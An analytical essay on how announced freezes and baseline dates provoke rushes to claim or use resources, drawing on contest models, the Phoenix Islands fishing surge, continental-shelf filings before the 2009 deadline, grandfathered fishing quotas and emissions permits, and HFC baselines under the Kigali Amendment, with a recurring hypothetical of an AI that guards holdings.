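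This result assumes that the rivals are identical, one payment secures the whole asset, and everyone respects the first claim. If people did respect first claims, announcing a freeze would change little, because they would already have raced for everything worth having. The announcement matters where claims are insecure. If an asset is worth 100 unprotected and 200 protected, like the valley above, and costs 150 to claim, nobody wants it until the announcement makes it worth more than the cost of claiming it, and then everybody does.

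### Fighting until the last day

Being first doesn't help if someone stronger can push you out. Haddock points out that "mightiest possession" explains far more of history than first possession does. The Normans, for example, conquered England even though they knew the Saxons had reached it before them.

For prizes of this kind economists often use a contest model, usually credited to Gordon Tullock. Each of n rivals spends some amount on soldiers, lawyers or lobbying, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If rival i spends x_i and the prize is worth V, that rival can expect to gain

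V · x_i / (x_1 + … + x_n) − x_i.

Each rival keeps adding to its spending until one more unit would bring in only one more unit of expected winnings. If the rivals are all alike, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

V(n − 1)/n.

Two rivals use up half the value of the prize, three use up two-thirds, and ten use up 90 per cent.

In this model the losers get nothing back, and the rivals can't strike a deal to share the prize and save their money. Both assumptions fit a war better than a lawsuit, which the parties can settle. The formula also leaves out the harm to anyone who isn't competing, such as the people who live in the valley.

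The two models differ on timing. People claim property too early when the first to possess it gets to keep it. But when it goes to whoever holds it on the baseline date, an army that seizes land a year ahead has to defend it for a year, so it does better to attack late. A freeze that covers both unclaimed and already held property would probably set off early claims to whatever nobody owns yet, then fighting over the rest in the last weeks before the date.

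### What keeps a rush small

High costs stop a rush only if claiming a holding costs more than its protection is worth. Otherwise, they save nothing, because equally matched rivals use up that value in the costs of racing to claim it.

Differences between rivals do more to limit the waste from a race. Suppose that claiming an asset costs one party 60 and its nearest rival 100. The rival won't move until the asset is worth 100, so the first party can claim it just before then and keep 40. Lueck and Miceli add that if everybody knows everybody else's costs, there may be no race, since only the claimant with the lowest cost can expect to win. But the others may buy the same technology, which restarts the race. The contest model gives a similar result. If both rivals value the prize at 100, they spend 50 between them, but if one of them values it at only 25, the total falls to 20.

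At worst, a rush can waste all the gains from claiming something first. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* notes that early models with identical users predicted this outcome, while later theory and observation found that some of the gains survive. A small rush can still be unfair, since sometimes there is little fighting because the weaker side has given up.

Doubt about whether the freeze will come also lowers the expected value of the prize. If the freeze has a 20 per cent chance of happening and is the only thing that makes the holding valuable, ten rivals for a prize of 100 spend a total of 18 instead of 90. Doubt deters people less when taking part is cheap. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, calls for tougher gun laws led to a surge in American gun sales. The Senate voted down the main proposals the following April, so the federal limits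 that many buyers had rushed to beat never took effect.

A designer can also make the prize smaller. Haddock recommends titles that expire, as patents do. If the AI guarded the valley for 20 years instead of forever, the guarantee would be worth about 125 instead of 200 to a holder who expected to lose the valley afterwards. He also proposes that the government claim everything first and auction it, so that the bidders' money goes to the treasury instead of into a race. He concedes that governments would then race one another to be the seller.

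### Sixteen months in the Phoenix Islands

The best-known attempt to measure such a rush comes from fishing. On 1 January 2015, the central Pacific island state of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area to all commercial fishing. The area covers 408,459 square kilometres, roughly the size of California. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) dates the first public mention of a full closure to 1 September 2013, which gave fishing crews sixteen months' warning.

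They used data from Global Fishing Watch, which tracks boats by satellite and uses algorithms to classify their movements as fishing or not fishing. For every day from January 2012 to December 2016, they calculated the hours of fishing per 1,000 square kilometres. They did the same for the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands, which are 500 to 1,000 kilometres away. Those waters have mostly the same species of tuna and are controlled by the same government, so a difference between the two areas should reflect the closure and not, say, a change in the price of tuna.

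Fishing in the two areas was nearly identical until August 2013, when it began to rise in the Phoenix Islands but stayed level in the comparison waters. McDermott and colleagues estimate that fishing in the Phoenix Islands increased by 130 per cent before the ban. After the ban, it fell almost to zero. The extra hours of fishing before the ban equalled the hours that the ban prevented in its first year and a half. This comparison measures fishing effort rather than fish, because nobody could observe the tuna stocks directly.

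The surge is surprising because competition in a free-for-all fishery should already have eliminated the profits, leaving no reason to send more boats. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the boats in the Phoenix Islands still had something to lose. Some had bought access rights from Kiribati, and some crews knew those waters better than anyone else. Each fleet's increase was roughly in proportion to how much it had fished there before, and South Korean boats dominated both before and during the surge. So the rush came mainly from fleets that already fished there rather than from newcomers.

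### Was it El Niño?

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, said that a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had caused the surge and that the closure had nothing to do with it. They said fishing had also risen across several countries' waters and on the high seas. The mechanism is plausible. According to the Pacific regional organisation SPC, catches by purse seiners, which encircle schools of tuna with a net, generally shift eastwards during an El Niño.

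McDermott and colleagues argue against a natural cause because fishing did not rise in the comparison waters, and the pattern stayed the same when they allowed for the sea surface temperature in each area. The timing also supports their argument. The gap between the two areas became statistically significant in late 2013, but the El Niño was strongest in 2015 and 2016, when the Phoenix Islands were already closed.

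However, tuna movements could have distorted this comparison. The Gilbert Islands lie west of the Phoenix Islands, and the Line Islands lie east. If tuna moved from the Gilbert Islands to the Phoenix Islands, fishing could have risen there without changing much in the other two groups combined. Surface temperature would reflect only part of that movement. The announcement probably had some effect, but 130 per cent is an unreliable estimate of its size.

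Researchers still use the finding. White (2026), for example, reports that past work has shown fishing can increase when a government announces a protected area. McDermott and colleagues estimated that if countries extended no-fishing zones to 30 per cent of every major fishing area, and each announcement had the same effect as in the Phoenix Islands, the share of the world's fisheries that are overfished would rise temporarily from 65 to 72 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on one disputed case.

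### Cutting the pines before the woodpeckers come

Landowners have also destroyed habitat to escape rules that would protect it. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a bird of the pine forests of the American South, gained protection under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. If a colony settled on private land, the owner risked costly limits on using the land. McDermott and colleagues recount how owners in North Carolina and elsewhere responded by cutting their trees before any birds could move in, and the woodpecker's habitat shrank.

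Neither model describes this well, because the owners already held the land and the timber and had no rivals for them. They were hurrying to cut the trees before the birds arrived and triggered the restrictions. They wasted the habitat and whatever the trees would have gained by growing longer.

A similar problem arises for an AI that protects people's homes. If the AI will guard whoever lives in a province on the baseline date, a government that wants the province empty has a reason to expel the inhabitants before then. A late baseline could therefore endanger the residents it is meant to protect.

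### A closure that caused no rush

On 15 September 2016 President Obama created the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument, which covers 12,275 square kilometres of the Atlantic off Massachusetts. A ban on most commercial fishing there began on 14 November, so crews had two months to fish more before it took effect. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, examines whether they did.

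His statistical tests showed no extra activity inside the monument. Several tuna boats did fish there in 2016 after the announcement, when none had in the same weeks of 2014 or 2015, but boats were just as active in nearby waters that nobody planned to close. Fishing was good in that part of the ocean that autumn. Squid and mackerel boats stayed away because it wasn't their season.

The monument is weak evidence that two months is too short for a rush, because the area was never worth much to these fleets. Even before the closure, they did over 99 per cent of their fishing elsewhere. President Trump reopened the monument in June 2020, and over the following months the boats still did more than 99 per cent of their fishing outside it. With so little to gain, they might not have rushed even with two years' notice. In a shorter article also called *The blue paradox*, Meng does recommend that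 governments act as soon as possible after the announcement when a fishery is near a point of no return.

### Using something up and claiming it

The fishing crews and the landowners were using something up before a ban, whereas a state that seizes a valley before a freeze wants to keep it. Lueck and Miceli use bison to explain the difference. If a hunter comes to own a bison by killing it, competition among hunters damages the herd. If the first person to claim the living herd owns all of it, the herd survives, and the waste is whatever resources people used trying to claim it first.

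Claiming a fishing ground before a freeze is worth much more than fishing it harder before a ban. A crew that doubles its catch in the last year before a ban gains one extra year's catch, while a party that holds the ground when a freeze begins also gets the catch of every later year, which at 5 per cent interest is worth twenty years' income. If only the size of the gain mattered, the rush before a freeze would be bigger than the one in the Phoenix Islands.

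Seizing land before a freeze also does longer-lasting damage than extra fishing before a ban. Meng thinks the Phoenix Islands closure did more good than harm overall, because the ban outlasted the year and a half needed to make up for the extra fishing. But if an army takes a valley in the months before a freeze, keeping the freeze in place longer doesn't make up for the loss, because the freeze protects what the army took.

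On the other hand, fishing in the Phoenix Islands was legal until the last day, and the boats met no armed resistance. Seizing a valley means killing people and risking sanctions or defeat. A government that would let its fleet catch more tuna may not be willing to start a war, whatever an AI has promised to protect afterwards. The fishing evidence is a better guide to claims that are cheap and legal, such as filing for an orbital slot or fencing land that nobody owns. Governments that extend their claims at sea before a deadline, and fishers who build up a catch record before officials hand out quotas, are even closer comparisons for such claims, because they expect to keep what they get.

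## Claims to the sea, from 1945 to the 2009 deadline

In 1945 most governments controlled only a narrow strip of sea along their coasts, often three nautical miles wide, and anyone could fish beyond it. Coastal states now hold exclusive rights to the fish, oil and minerals of more than a third of the ocean. They gained nearly all of this by publishing claims, with very little fighting. The first wave of claims began in the 1940s with no deadline, and the second peaked in the spring of 2009, just before one. Comparing the two helps to show how much a known deadline adds to states' ordinary wish to match their neighbours.

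### What Truman claimed

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman issued two proclamations about the sea off American coasts. One dealt with the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes gently from a continent before the bottom drops off. *President Truman's Proclamations on U.S. Policy Concerning Natural Resources of Sea Bed* (1945) cites as the motive the world's long-term need for new sources of oil and other minerals, which experts believed lay under much of the shelf.

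Truman (1945) declared that the resources of the continental shelf off the US coast belonged to the United States. He argued that the shelf is an extension of the land, that oil deposits under the shore often extend out to sea, and that a country has to watch what happens off its coast for its own safety.

In the other proclamation, the United States said it would set up zones to conserve fish in the high seas near its coast. It would make the rules alone where only Americans had fished, and jointly with other governments where those countries' crews had fished too.

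Truman claimed the resources of the shelf but not the water above it, which stayed open to any ship. He left the boundaries with neighbouring countries to negotiation. He gave no limit in miles, though a press release put the edge of the shelf at a depth of about 100 fathoms, or 183 metres. *Executive Order 9633* (1945), which Truman signed the same day, put the resources under the Secretary of the Interior until Congress passed a law. Making the claim took a few pages of text and did not require sending any ships.

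### How 200 miles caught on

Mexico made a claim a month later. A list by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) also includes Argentine decrees of January 1944 and October 1946, and claims by Chile and Peru in mid-1947. Five countries had made six claims in under four years.

Chile and Peru had little use for a claim like Truman's, because their seabed drops steeply into a trench, leaving them hardly any shelf. They instead claimed the sea itself, including its fish, out to 200 nautical miles. In August 1952 they and Ecuador signed the Santiago Declaration, which claimed sole sovereignty and jurisdiction over the sea and seabed to at least that distance. The United States, whose tuna boats worked those waters, objected. It had a wide shelf and a long-range fishing fleet, so it preferred a rule that gave coastal states the seabed and left the fish to everyone.

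Dunlap's *Truman proclamations* (2021) calls Truman's claim to the minerals of the continental shelf the first unilateral one, and credits his two proclamations with setting off a chain reaction. Argentina's 1944 decree casts doubt on the first point. The second is more convincing, because two countries with almost no shelf to drill made their own claims soon afterward. Better drilling equipment might have led several governments to act independently at about the same time, but it doesn't explain those two claims. Chile's declaration also cites the American, Mexican and Argentine ones by date.

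This was mainly imitation, since nobody had announced a date after which new claims would fail. But the later governments claimed more than the first one had, and a government that publishes a modest claim can't stop others from using it as a precedent for a larger one.

### A law passed in some haste

The United Nations held its first conference on the law of the sea in 1958. The conference produced a treaty that defined the continental shelf as the seabed out to a depth of 200 metres, or further if anyone could exploit the resources there. A country's shelf therefore grew whenever drilling technology improved. The countries attending didn't agree on how wide a territorial sea should be, so the UN called a second conference for March 1960.

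Indonesia, which consists of thousands of islands, wanted the world to treat the waters between them as its own. On 18 February 1960, four weeks before the conference opened, it passed a law that drew lines around the whole archipelago. Decades later, in its dispute with Malaysia over Ligitan and Sipadan, Indonesia told the International Court of Justice that officials had prepared this law "in some haste". Indonesia had wanted a precedent for archipelagic waters in place before the delegates met.

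Haste was a convenient excuse for Indonesia, because the law had left out both disputed islands. But the dates fit that explanation, since Indonesia had first announced the idea in December 1957, about ten weeks before the 1958 conference.

The 1960 conference ended without agreement, but the 1982 convention accepted the idea of archipelagic waters. Indonesia's law was an early move to influence which rule the delegates would choose, which is different from seizing a valley before a freeze. If an AI's designers announced that they would base its rules on existing practice, governments would probably create new practices quickly.

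### A moratorium with no outer edge

By the late 1960s, mining companies were interested in the metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor. Developing countries feared that the few states with the right technology would take them all. On 15 December 1969 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium under which states and companies would not exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international system existed, and no claim there would be recognised. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions (*Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed*, 1969). Support came mostly from developing countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted against the resolution, which wasn't binding.

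The moratorium also lacked a boundary that claimants couldn't move, which any freeze on unclaimed territory needs. It covered whatever lay beyond national jurisdiction, but a year later the UN General Assembly (1970) conceded in a declaration that the precise limits of that area "are yet to be determined". A state that wanted part of the protected seabed could extend its own jurisdiction over it first. Brazil claimed a territorial sea of 200 miles in March 1970, three months after the moratorium vote. Several Latin American countries had already made 200-mile claims, so the moratorium may not have been the reason, but it did nothing to discourage such claims.

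A third conference began in 1973 and produced UNCLOS, with its 200-mile zones, in 1982. The convention also gives coastal states the seabed farther out where it is a natural continuation of the land. Many governments acted before the text was finished. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and the countries of the European Community all moved to 200-mile fishing limits in 1976 and 1977.

I doubt that fear of missing a cutoff explains much of this apparent rush, because the drafts already gave every coastal state 200 miles, whether or not it had claimed them. Claiming early gave a state a few more years of fishing but no larger permanent share.

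The convention created the International Seabed Authority for the deep seabed. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the authority put off its mining rules again in July 2026, more than 56 years after the moratorium vote.

### Why the deadline fell on 13 May 2009

A state that wants to claim seabed beyond 200 miles has to send evidence to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a body of 21 experts in geology, geophysics and hydrography. UNCLOS gives each state ten years to do this from the day the convention enters into force for that state. The first deadlines would have fallen in November 2004.

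Governments needed expensive depth soundings and seismic surveys, and for years they didn't know what the commission would accept. The United Nations' *Issues with respect to article 4 of Annex II to the Convention* recounts how a group of Pacific states raised these problems in 2001. The commission had adopted its technical guidelines only on 13 May 1999, so the parties to the convention agreed to start the ten years then for every state that had joined earlier. This moved the deadline for those states to 13 May 2009. Australia still filed on 15 November 2004, one day before its original ten years ran out.

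The parties gave states more relief in June 2008. A state that couldn't finish its submission in time could meet the deadline by filing "preliminary information", a placeholder with a rough outer limit, a description of progress so far and a planned date for the full submission.

The table counts the filings, using the dates in the United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS* and *Preliminary information indicative of the outer limits of the continental shelf*.

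| Period | Full submissions | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 to December 2008 | 16 | 0 |
| January to March 2009 | 4 | 0 |
| April 2009 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 to 13 May 2009 | 21 | 35 |

All 21 full submissions in May arrived between the 4th and the 12th. Equatorial Guinea's placeholder came a day late, but the UN listed it with the others.

### Deadline or imitation?

Governments may have hurried to file because they saw their neighbours doing so. States that joined the convention later provide a check, because they had later deadlines. If imitation had been the main cause, we would expect them to have filed in the spring of 2009 too.

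Several states waited until just before their own deadlines to file. Canada, whose ten years ended on 7 December 2013, filed its Atlantic submission and a placeholder for the Arctic the day before. Liberia filed in October 2018, two days before its deadline. Denmark filed the first of its five submissions in April 2009, more than five years early, but filed the last on 15 December 2014, one day before its deadline.

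So the deadline largely determined when states filed. It is harder to tell whether it made them claim seabed they would otherwise have left alone. The Jakarta Post's *The race to secure larger continental shelves* (2009) called the total of around 70 states surprising, but we don't know how many would have made claims without a deadline. The United States, which never joined the convention and so had no deadline, still announced the limits of its extended shelf in 2023. That suggests a deadline mostly brings claims forward, though one country is weak evidence.

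It is also odd that states hurried, because the convention set no penalty for being late. Several delegations said in 2001 that a state's rights to its shelf are inherent and that missing the deadline wouldn't affect those rights. Not everyone felt safe relying on this, and the Commonwealth Secretariat commissioned a legal opinion from Philippe Sands, a London barrister, which was to cover countries that missed the date.

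Even a small doubt is enough to make a cheap claim worthwhile. Let V be the value of the seabed, c the cost of filing, and p the probability that a state which misses the deadline loses its rights. Filing on time pays when

pV > c.

Suppose the seabed is worth $1 billion. Rushing a full submission that costs $10 million is worthwhile only if p is above 1 in 100, but sending a placeholder that costs $50,000 is worthwhile if p is above just 1 in 20,000. These figures are invented, but they show why so many governments that weren't ready to make a full submission sent a placeholder.

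### Claims on paper

Under UNCLOS, a state's rights to its continental shelf don't depend on occupying it or proclaiming them, so no state had to station soldiers on the seabed to strengthen its claim. In 2007 a Russian mini-submarine planted a flag under the North Pole. Dialogue Earth's *UN deadline reached for seabed claims* called this the most spectacular claim of all, but it gained Russia no rights.

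On the day of the deadline, the commission's secretary, Hariharan Pakshi Rajan, told reporters that filing ahead of other countries did not reinforce a claim either, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Secretary of Commission on Limits of Continental Shelf*. The main advantage was an earlier place in the queue. States therefore lacked the reason to race that leads to so much waste in the economists' models, which helps explain why most filed so late.

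The result was peaceful more because of this rule than because paperwork cost little. If UNCLOS had given the outer shelf to whoever was drilling there on 13 May 2009, states would have had a reason to send rigs and warships. An AI's designers could use the same approach for anything they can divide by facts that claimants can't change, such as the shape of the seabed. They couldn't use it to divide provinces by who controls them, because claimants can change that.

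Paper claims can still cause trouble. On 6 May 2009 Malaysia and Vietnam filed a joint submission for part of the South China Sea. China protested the next day and attached a map with a dashed line around most of the sea. The dispute was much older, but the deadline forced governments to record claims that some had been content to leave vague.

### The queue in 2026

Placeholders let governments meet the deadline and do the work later. Cuba sent one on 12 May 2009 and a full submission less than three weeks afterwards. Brunei, Cameroon and the Republic of the Congo also sent placeholders that month, but by the end of August 2026 none of those three had a full submission in the UN's table. A designer who copies this device should make placeholders expire, because otherwise a government can maintain a vague claim indefinitely just by sending a letter.

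The table showed 98 original submissions by then, and the commission had made recommendations on 35 of them. Of the 50 individual and joint submissions that met the 2009 deadline, 16 were still waiting. The commission has nonetheless moved faster than it expected. In June 2009 its chairman told the parties that it would reach Cuba's submission, then the last in line, in about 2030, according to a United Nations report of the meeting. It finished with Cuba's submission in February 2025, by which time it was running far more than the three working groups it had allowed itself in 2009.

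The commission doesn't examine submissions over disputed territory unless the parties to the dispute agree, which is why the British submission for the Falkland Islands has been stuck since 2009. More experts therefore won't clear the whole queue. An AI could check seismic data much faster than 21 part-time experts, but it would still need a rule for deciding who owns the coast.

Only 20 members of the International Seabed Authority had taken the final step of depositing charts or coordinates of their shelf's outer limits with it by 31 March 2026 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Xinhua's *Russia rejects U.S. unilateral expansion of continental shelf boundaries* (2026) reports that in July Russia refused to recognise the American limits in the Arctic and the Bering Sea, and called any unilateral American development of the seabed there unacceptable. An AI told to protect every country's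 shelf as it stands today would have no agreed map for much of the outer seabed, although the 2009 deadline was supposed to produce one.

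## Allocating rights by past use in fisheries and emissions

Filing early for a continental shelf gained a state no extra seabed, because the size of the shelf depends on geology. A fishing crew can improve its catch record just by fishing more. Governments that limit fishing or pollution still usually give out the new rights in proportion to past use, a method called grandfathering. The regulator picks a base period, works out each party's average use h in those years, and divides the total Q so that party i receives

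q_i = Q · h_i / (h_1 + … + h_n).

The base period serves the same purpose as a baseline date, but rights depend on how much people used over several years instead of on who held what on one day. Fishers call their record of past use a catch history.

### Why the heaviest users get the most

Grandfathering is by far the most common way to divide a fishery. According to *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, from the University of Hawaii's economic research organisation (UHERO), 54 per cent of the world's major catch share fisheries allocated the catch by historical records alone, and 91 per cent used them at least in part. Only 6 per cent used equal shares and 3 per cent auctions.

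The main reason for allocating rights by past use, or grandfathering, is that existing users are more likely to consent to it. If a fleet has to cut its catch by a fifth, grandfathering cuts every boat's catch by a fifth. An auction would make owners pay for fish they used to catch for free, and equal shares would take the most from the biggest boats, whose owners can best afford to challenge the cut in court. Another reason is that owners have relied on their past catch. An owner who borrowed to buy a boat, expecting a normal year's catch, may go bankrupt without it.

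The obvious objection is that the boats that did most to deplete a fish stock get the largest share of what is left. Similarly, a factory that cut its emissions early gets fewer permits than a rival that didn't, and a deckhand who never owned a boat gets no quota. Shareholders can also come to confuse their catch privileges with property rights, as CAFS's *Fair Shares?* (2026), a review of four American programmes from Vermont Law School's food systems centre, argues.

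Economists often argue that the first division of permits hardly matters for efficiency if people can trade them, because those who can use them best will buy them. The starting shares then determine who gets rich but not who ends up fishing. This argument only works if nobody can change their share by changing their behaviour, and they can if the base period is still to come.

### What one extra tonne earns

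Suppose a government announces that factories will receive free pollution permits for ten years. Each year, a factory will get 0.8 permits per tonne of its average emissions over a three-year base period that is about to begin. Permits will sell for 50 each, and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

One extra tonne in one base year raises the three-year average by a third of a tonne. That earns 0.8/3, or about 0.27 permits a year, worth 13.33. Ten yearly payments of 13.33, starting a year from now, are worth

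13.33 × (1 − 1.05^(−10)) / 0.05 ≈ 103

today. The extra tonne therefore earns about twice the price of a permit. A factory owner would do well to keep an old boiler running at a loss, so long as the loss is under 103 per tonne. (An extra tonne in the first base year earns a bit less, about 93, because its owner waits two years longer for the permits.)

The regulator can change the rule in several ways.

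| Base period | Value of one extra tonne in one year |
|---|---|
| Next three years | 103 |
| Next ten years | 31 |
| Best three of the next ten years | Up to 103 |
| Next three years, with half the permits shared equally | 51 |
| Three years already past | 0 |

A longer base period keeps the reward for adding tonnes but makes it more expensive to earn. A factory that adds a tonne in each year of a ten-year base period earns about as much in total as one that does so in a three-year period. If each extra tonne costs 40, the factory spends 120 under the three-year rule, which is less than it earns, and 400 under the ten-year rule, which is more.

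Letting people pick their best years is popular because it protects anyone whose boat broke down or whose factory burned. But it does nothing to discourage people from inflating their record of use. If the qualifying years are still to come, a fisher can catch as much as possible in three of them and less in the rest.

### Fishing for history

In a fishery the total catch is usually fixed, so one boat's gain comes out of the others' shares. Take ten boats that each catch 100 tonnes a year. If one of them raises its catch to 120 tonnes during the base period, its share goes from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent. If all ten do it, every share stays at 10 per cent, but the fleet burns more diesel and takes an extra 200 tonnes of fish from the sea each year.

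It is hard to prove that crews fish more in order to build a catch record, because crews in an open fishery are racing each other for fish anyway. Iceland's boats caught about 4,000 tonnes of mackerel in 2006 and more than 110,000 tonnes in 2008. By 2010 Iceland was negotiating with the European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands over shares of the stock, and it used its recent catches to support its claim. But warmer water had brought the mackerel into Iceland's zone, so its crews would have fished for them even with no negotiations in prospect. The case shows how quickly a fleet can build a catch record, but not how much of the fishing was done for that purpose.

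In evidence to Canada's parliament recorded by openparliament.ca, however, a witness on fisheries policy couldn't recall owners investing in bigger boats to win a larger share of coming quotas. He thought it would be too risky, since an owner might end up with less. This is reasonable for new boats, which are expensive and worth little if the quota never arrives or officials base it on other years. But he wasn't talking about taking an existing boat out for an extra week, which is much cheaper.

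The designers of quota schemes have mostly relied on old records. The first American programme of individual tradable quotas under the country's main fisheries law covered surf clams and ocean quahogs, and the National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) describes the catch limits and restrictions on fishing time that came before it. For surf clams off the mid-Atlantic states, the regulators started in 1990 with catches from 1979 to 1988, dropped each boat's two worst years, and based a fifth of the allocation on the size of the boat. Alaska's halibut programme, which began in 1995, used each owner's best five years out of the seven from 1984 to 1990. With windows like these the best-years rule is harmless, because nobody can go back and fish harder in 1984. (Some regulators also publish a control date, after which new catches may not count.)

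### From past emissions to benchmarks

The European Union's carbon market began in 2005, and for its first eight years governments gave companies nearly all their permits for free, mostly according to past emissions. Governments collected much of the data in a hurry from the companies themselves, which could gain more permits by overstating their past emissions. In spring 2006 the first verified figures showed that plants had emitted about 4 per cent less in 2005 than their permits allowed, and the permit price fell by about half within weeks. Some of the surplus came from real cuts in emissions and some from estimates that were too high, and economists have never fully determined how much came from each.

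The European Commission used 2005 emissions figures to help set national limits for 2008 to 2012, so a country whose plants had cut their emissions early faced a tighter limit.

The rules changed in 2013. Most power companies, which had been charging customers for permits they got for free, now had to buy them at auction. Factories exposed to foreign competition still received free permits, but by benchmark:

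free permits = benchmark emissions per tonne of product × past output.

The benchmark is based on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants making that product. Suppose two steelworks each make a million tonnes a year, one emitting 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other 1.5. Grandfathering gives the dirtier plant 2 million permits and the cleaner one 1.5 million. With a benchmark of 1.5, both get 1.5 million, and the dirtier plant has to cut its emissions or buy permits for the remaining 500,000 tonnes.

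This is an improvement because burning more coal in a base year no longer earns a company more free allowances, though making more steel still does. For 2026 to 2030 the base years are 2019 to 2023, which the EU chose in 2018, before they began. Companies have less incentive to inflate output than they had to inflate emissions, because they must sell or store the extra steel.

### When this year's use earns next year's rights

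A regulator might update the base period every year instead of fixing one, so that each year's use earns rights for the next. This is a rolling baseline applied to permits.

Let p be the permit price, a the number of permits that a tonne emitted today earns next year, and r the interest rate. A factory that emits a tonne uses up a permit worth p, but gets back a permits a year later. The real cost of the tonne is

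p − a·p / (1 + r).

With the same numbers as before (p = 50, a = 0.8, r = 0.05), the factory pays about 12 instead of 50, so it has much less reason to cut.

If the regulator also caps total emissions, factories can't all respond by emitting more. Instead, they bid up the price of permits to 210, where the real cost of a tonne is 50 again. If every polluter is under the same rule, this does little harm beyond an alarming permit price. It does more harm when some polluters get updated permits and others don't. A power station that has to buy all its permits would pay the full 210 for a tonne that costs the factory next door 50, so it would make very expensive cuts while the factory ignored cheap ones.

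Updating allocations according to output works like a subsidy for production, which governments sometimes want in order to stop factories moving abroad. But any updating rule gives people a continuing reason to inflate their use, while a fixed three-year base period gives them one only until it ends. In parts of the American West, a farmer who leaves a water right unused for several years can lose it, and so has a reason to irrigate even in a wet year.

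### A base period that closes this month

In October 2016, governments meeting in Rwanda agreed the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the powerful greenhouse gases in most fridges and air conditioners. For most developing countries, including China, the base years are 2020 to 2022 and the freeze began in 2024. For ten hot countries, including India, the base years run from 2024 to the end of 2026 and the freeze begins in January 2028.

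Rich countries got base years of 2011 to 2013, which had already passed, so they couldn't raise their baselines by using more HFCs. Developing countries all got future years, and some had wanted even later ones. A comparison by the Shakti Foundation, an Indian climate organisation, shows that China had proposed a window between 2019 and 2025 in July 2016, and that India accepted base years four years earlier than it had wanted in order to reach the final deal. Latin American countries had proposed 2017 to 2019, earlier than the years they got. Late dates were defensible because HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, and an early baseline would have tied poor countries' limits to their use at a time when few of their people had air conditioning.

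A country's limit is its average HFC consumption in the base years, plus 65 per cent of an older baseline for HCFCs, the ozone-damaging coolants that HFCs were replacing. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so imported gas stored in a warehouse counts as consumed. An importer who stockpiles in a base year raises the national limit and still has the gas to sell after the freeze.

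The reward is large. For India's group, one extra tonne in one base year raises the limit by a third of a tonne from 2028. The limit then falls by 10 per cent in 2032, 20 per cent in 2037 and 30 per cent in 2042, before the big cut in 2047. Adding up those years gives

(4 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.7) / 3 ≈ 5.3

extra tonnes. And unlike the fishing boats, a country that pads its record takes nothing from its neighbours' shares. It raises the limit for the whole world.

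### Did China's producers race?

The best evidence that anyone acted on this comes from China. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), a Chinese chemical trade article, reported that some producers had built HFC plants faster to be ready for the base years and compete for quotas. They had seen prices jump when China put quotas on the previous generation of coolants. In 2019 alone, the industry added capacity for 170,000 tonnes a year of the three main HFCs.

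The bet seems to have succeeded. The government based each company's 2024 quota on its verified output in the base years, according to a statement by the producer Juhua, carried by the financial news service Gelonghui. HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, the Chinese appliance makers' association. The government banned new capacity for five common HFCs from the start of 2022, with a year of the base period still to run, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. The ban kept out latecomers, but existing plants could keep running at full capacity.

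Production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last of those base years, and fell in 2023, when no limit yet applied to them. A draft of the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) calls this fall a significant achievement. It is also what you'd expect if companies had produced more to raise the baseline and stopped once the base years ended. Both could be true, and weaker demand or a switch to other gases would produce the same fall in the totals. I'd put a good deal of weight on the plants, where the trade press reported the motive at the time, and much less on the fall.

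### Room to grow without cheating

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that several of the smaller countries submitting plans that December had reported HFC use that varied sharply or showed "anomalously large increases" during the base years (EIA, 2025). Of the eleven countries in that batch with base years of 2020 to 2022, five used less in 2024 than their base-year average, with Tanzania down 21 per cent. These falls could be a sign of earlier stockpiling, but the other six countries used more, and in a small country one big shipment can greatly change a year's figure.

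Most of the slack in the HFC limits comes from the formula itself and required no cheating. The formula gave countries credit for 65 per cent of their old HCFC baseline, although on average they were using only 41 per cent of it during the base years. Botswana's limit is two and a half times its average HFC use in 2020 to 2022, almost entirely because of this credit. By 2024 its use had risen to within 0.04 per cent of the limit. Of the 73 national plans approved before the meeting, 61 allow more HFC use in 2029 than in the base years. China also has slack, with 2023 consumption at 85 per cent of its cap, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*.

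Governments can also revise their figures after the base period ends. At one meeting in 2025, the treaty's compliance committee considered ten requests to revise HFC baselines and recommended approving seven, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Somalia asked to revise its figure for 2022, which would raise its limit by 16 per cent, though it agreed to keep its original target for 2029. Some requests surely correct honest mistakes by small customs offices. Rich countries revise their figures too, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2023) amended its consumption baseline to reflect updated data. But as long as governments can revise the figures for a base period, they could still pad them after it ends.

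### India's two dates

Indian companies are building HFC capacity quickly. In its *Q3 & Nine Months FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Navin Fluorine said it expected up to 15,000 tonnes a year of new capacity to start between October and December 2026. SRF, one of the country's largest producers, is expanding beyond 65,000 tonnes a year. Its managers told investors in May that the expansion was mainly to meet demand but would also let the company use its whole quota, according to AlphaStreet's *SRF Limited (SRF) Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

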